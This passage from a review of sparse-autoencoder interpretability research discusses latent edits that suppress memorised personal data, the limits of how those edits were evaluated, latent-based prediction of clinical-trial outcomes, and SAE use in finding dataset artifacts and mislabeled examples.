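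In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an edit of this form, with $\alpha = -2$, to stop models from repeating personal data. They trained three models on artificial medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each type of data at each of three layers, they chose the latent whose edit most reduced the probability of the correct data.

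Seventeen of the 36 edits lowered that probability, which is the usual standard for success. The team also required the edit to push the correct tokens down the model's ranking of candidates, and to have at least five times the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. Only one edit passed, for names at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It changed accuracy on three knowledge tests by at most one point, while two of the failed edits lowered it by 12 to 34 points. Many of the edits that met the usual standard probably did so by disrupting the model in general.

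The tests show that many edits affected too much, whereas absorption would make an edit miss some of its targets. Lee and colleagues point out that their edit does nothing where the latent is inactive, so they don't need to mark where the personal data are. This is convenient if the latent has high recall. But if some email addresses activate only a more specific latent, the edit would miss them, and the team did not measure how often this happened.

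In a second experiment, they chose latents that often fired just before the personal data and removed them one at a time. They compared how much of the model's memory of the data remained with how much remained after a random change. For 146 of 150 latents, the ratio of these amounts was between 0.5 and 2, which they counted as no different from random. This range is so wide that, if the random change had no effect, a latent whose removal erased 40% of the memory would have a ratio of 0.6 and still count as no different. The experiment could therefore overlook a memory that several latents share.

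### What groups of latents can recover

If one latent misses part of a concept, adding others can help. In the DeepMind tests, probes on five or more latents performed nearly as well as the linear probe, but still did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

The number of latents a group needs depends on how the missed cases are distributed. Suppose a general latent has 70% recall. If four specific latents each cover another 5% of cases, the group reaches 90%. If the missed cases are spread across many rare words and each specific latent covers only 0.5% of cases, adding 15 of them raises recall only to 77.5%. Detecting first letters is probably closer to the second case, and detecting a concept with a few common subtypes is probably closer to the first.

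In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) uses groups of latents to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their written plans, a task where no single concept gives the answer. A language model named 11,082 latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, and Shen kept the 1,772 (about 16%) whose names passed a detection test.

For each task, a sparse probe learned from past trials which of these latents predicted the outcome. The probe for whether a trial would be completed used 162 latents and had a balanced accuracy of 65.2%, where guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, scored 61.0% unaided and 71.2% when also given the names of the relevant latents and how each was associated with past outcomes. Across all five tasks, its score rose by 9.6 to 12.0 points with this information.

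The content of this evidence mattered. When Shen reversed the associations, accuracy fell below the unaided score on every task, though the drop on one task could have been chance. The latents' names alone did not improve accuracy. The SAE also made the evidence easier to put into words, since about twice as large a share of units could be named with it as with the model's neurons or a random dictionary.

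This method tolerates gaps in recall better than a search by label does. If a latent for "histological confirmation of cancer" misses some kinds of cancer, the association is still correct for the trials on which the latent fires, and the probe uses only those trials. The gap can still make the explanation misleading, because a reader who sees the latent's name may assume that the association holds for all kinds of cancer.

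### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Researchers can train an SAE without first choosing a concept and collecting examples of it, as a linear probe requires, so they can use it to find concepts that nobody thought to test. Low recall matters less for this use because a latent that fires on half the examples of an unexpected pattern can still reveal the pattern. A researcher can then collect more examples and train a probe for it.

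The DeepMind team found such a pattern in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing detectors. The linear probes also benefited from the cleanup, so the comparison does not reflect the SAE's contribution to it.

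Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. The output of a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the apparently mislabeled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, the team used a punctuation latent to discover that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a period and human texts in a space.

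One of their latents also identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was wrong: "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the labels for Italy would have missed this latent, which they found by ranking latents by how differently they fire on two sets of texts.

Logistic regression could also make the dataset discoveries. It flagged the mislabeled sentences, and running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text showed that the probe was responding to punctuation. SAEs are convenient because public sites already offer labels and examples for many latents, but training a new SAE is expensive. Researchers are still developing SAEs for this kind of exploration. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call SAEs a valuable tool and present early work on a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

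Marks sees another use for labeled latents, which depends more on recall. Suppose a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies has learned to rely on gender, and nobody has data that separate gender from profession. One can inspect the latents the classifier uses and switch off those related to gender. This worked in an experiment by Marks and colleagues, although he notes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task. Absorption could leave such an edit incomplete. In the small model trained on children's stories, the wider SAE's latent for female words did not fire on "Lily", so switching it off would leave in place whatever "Lily" conveys about gender.
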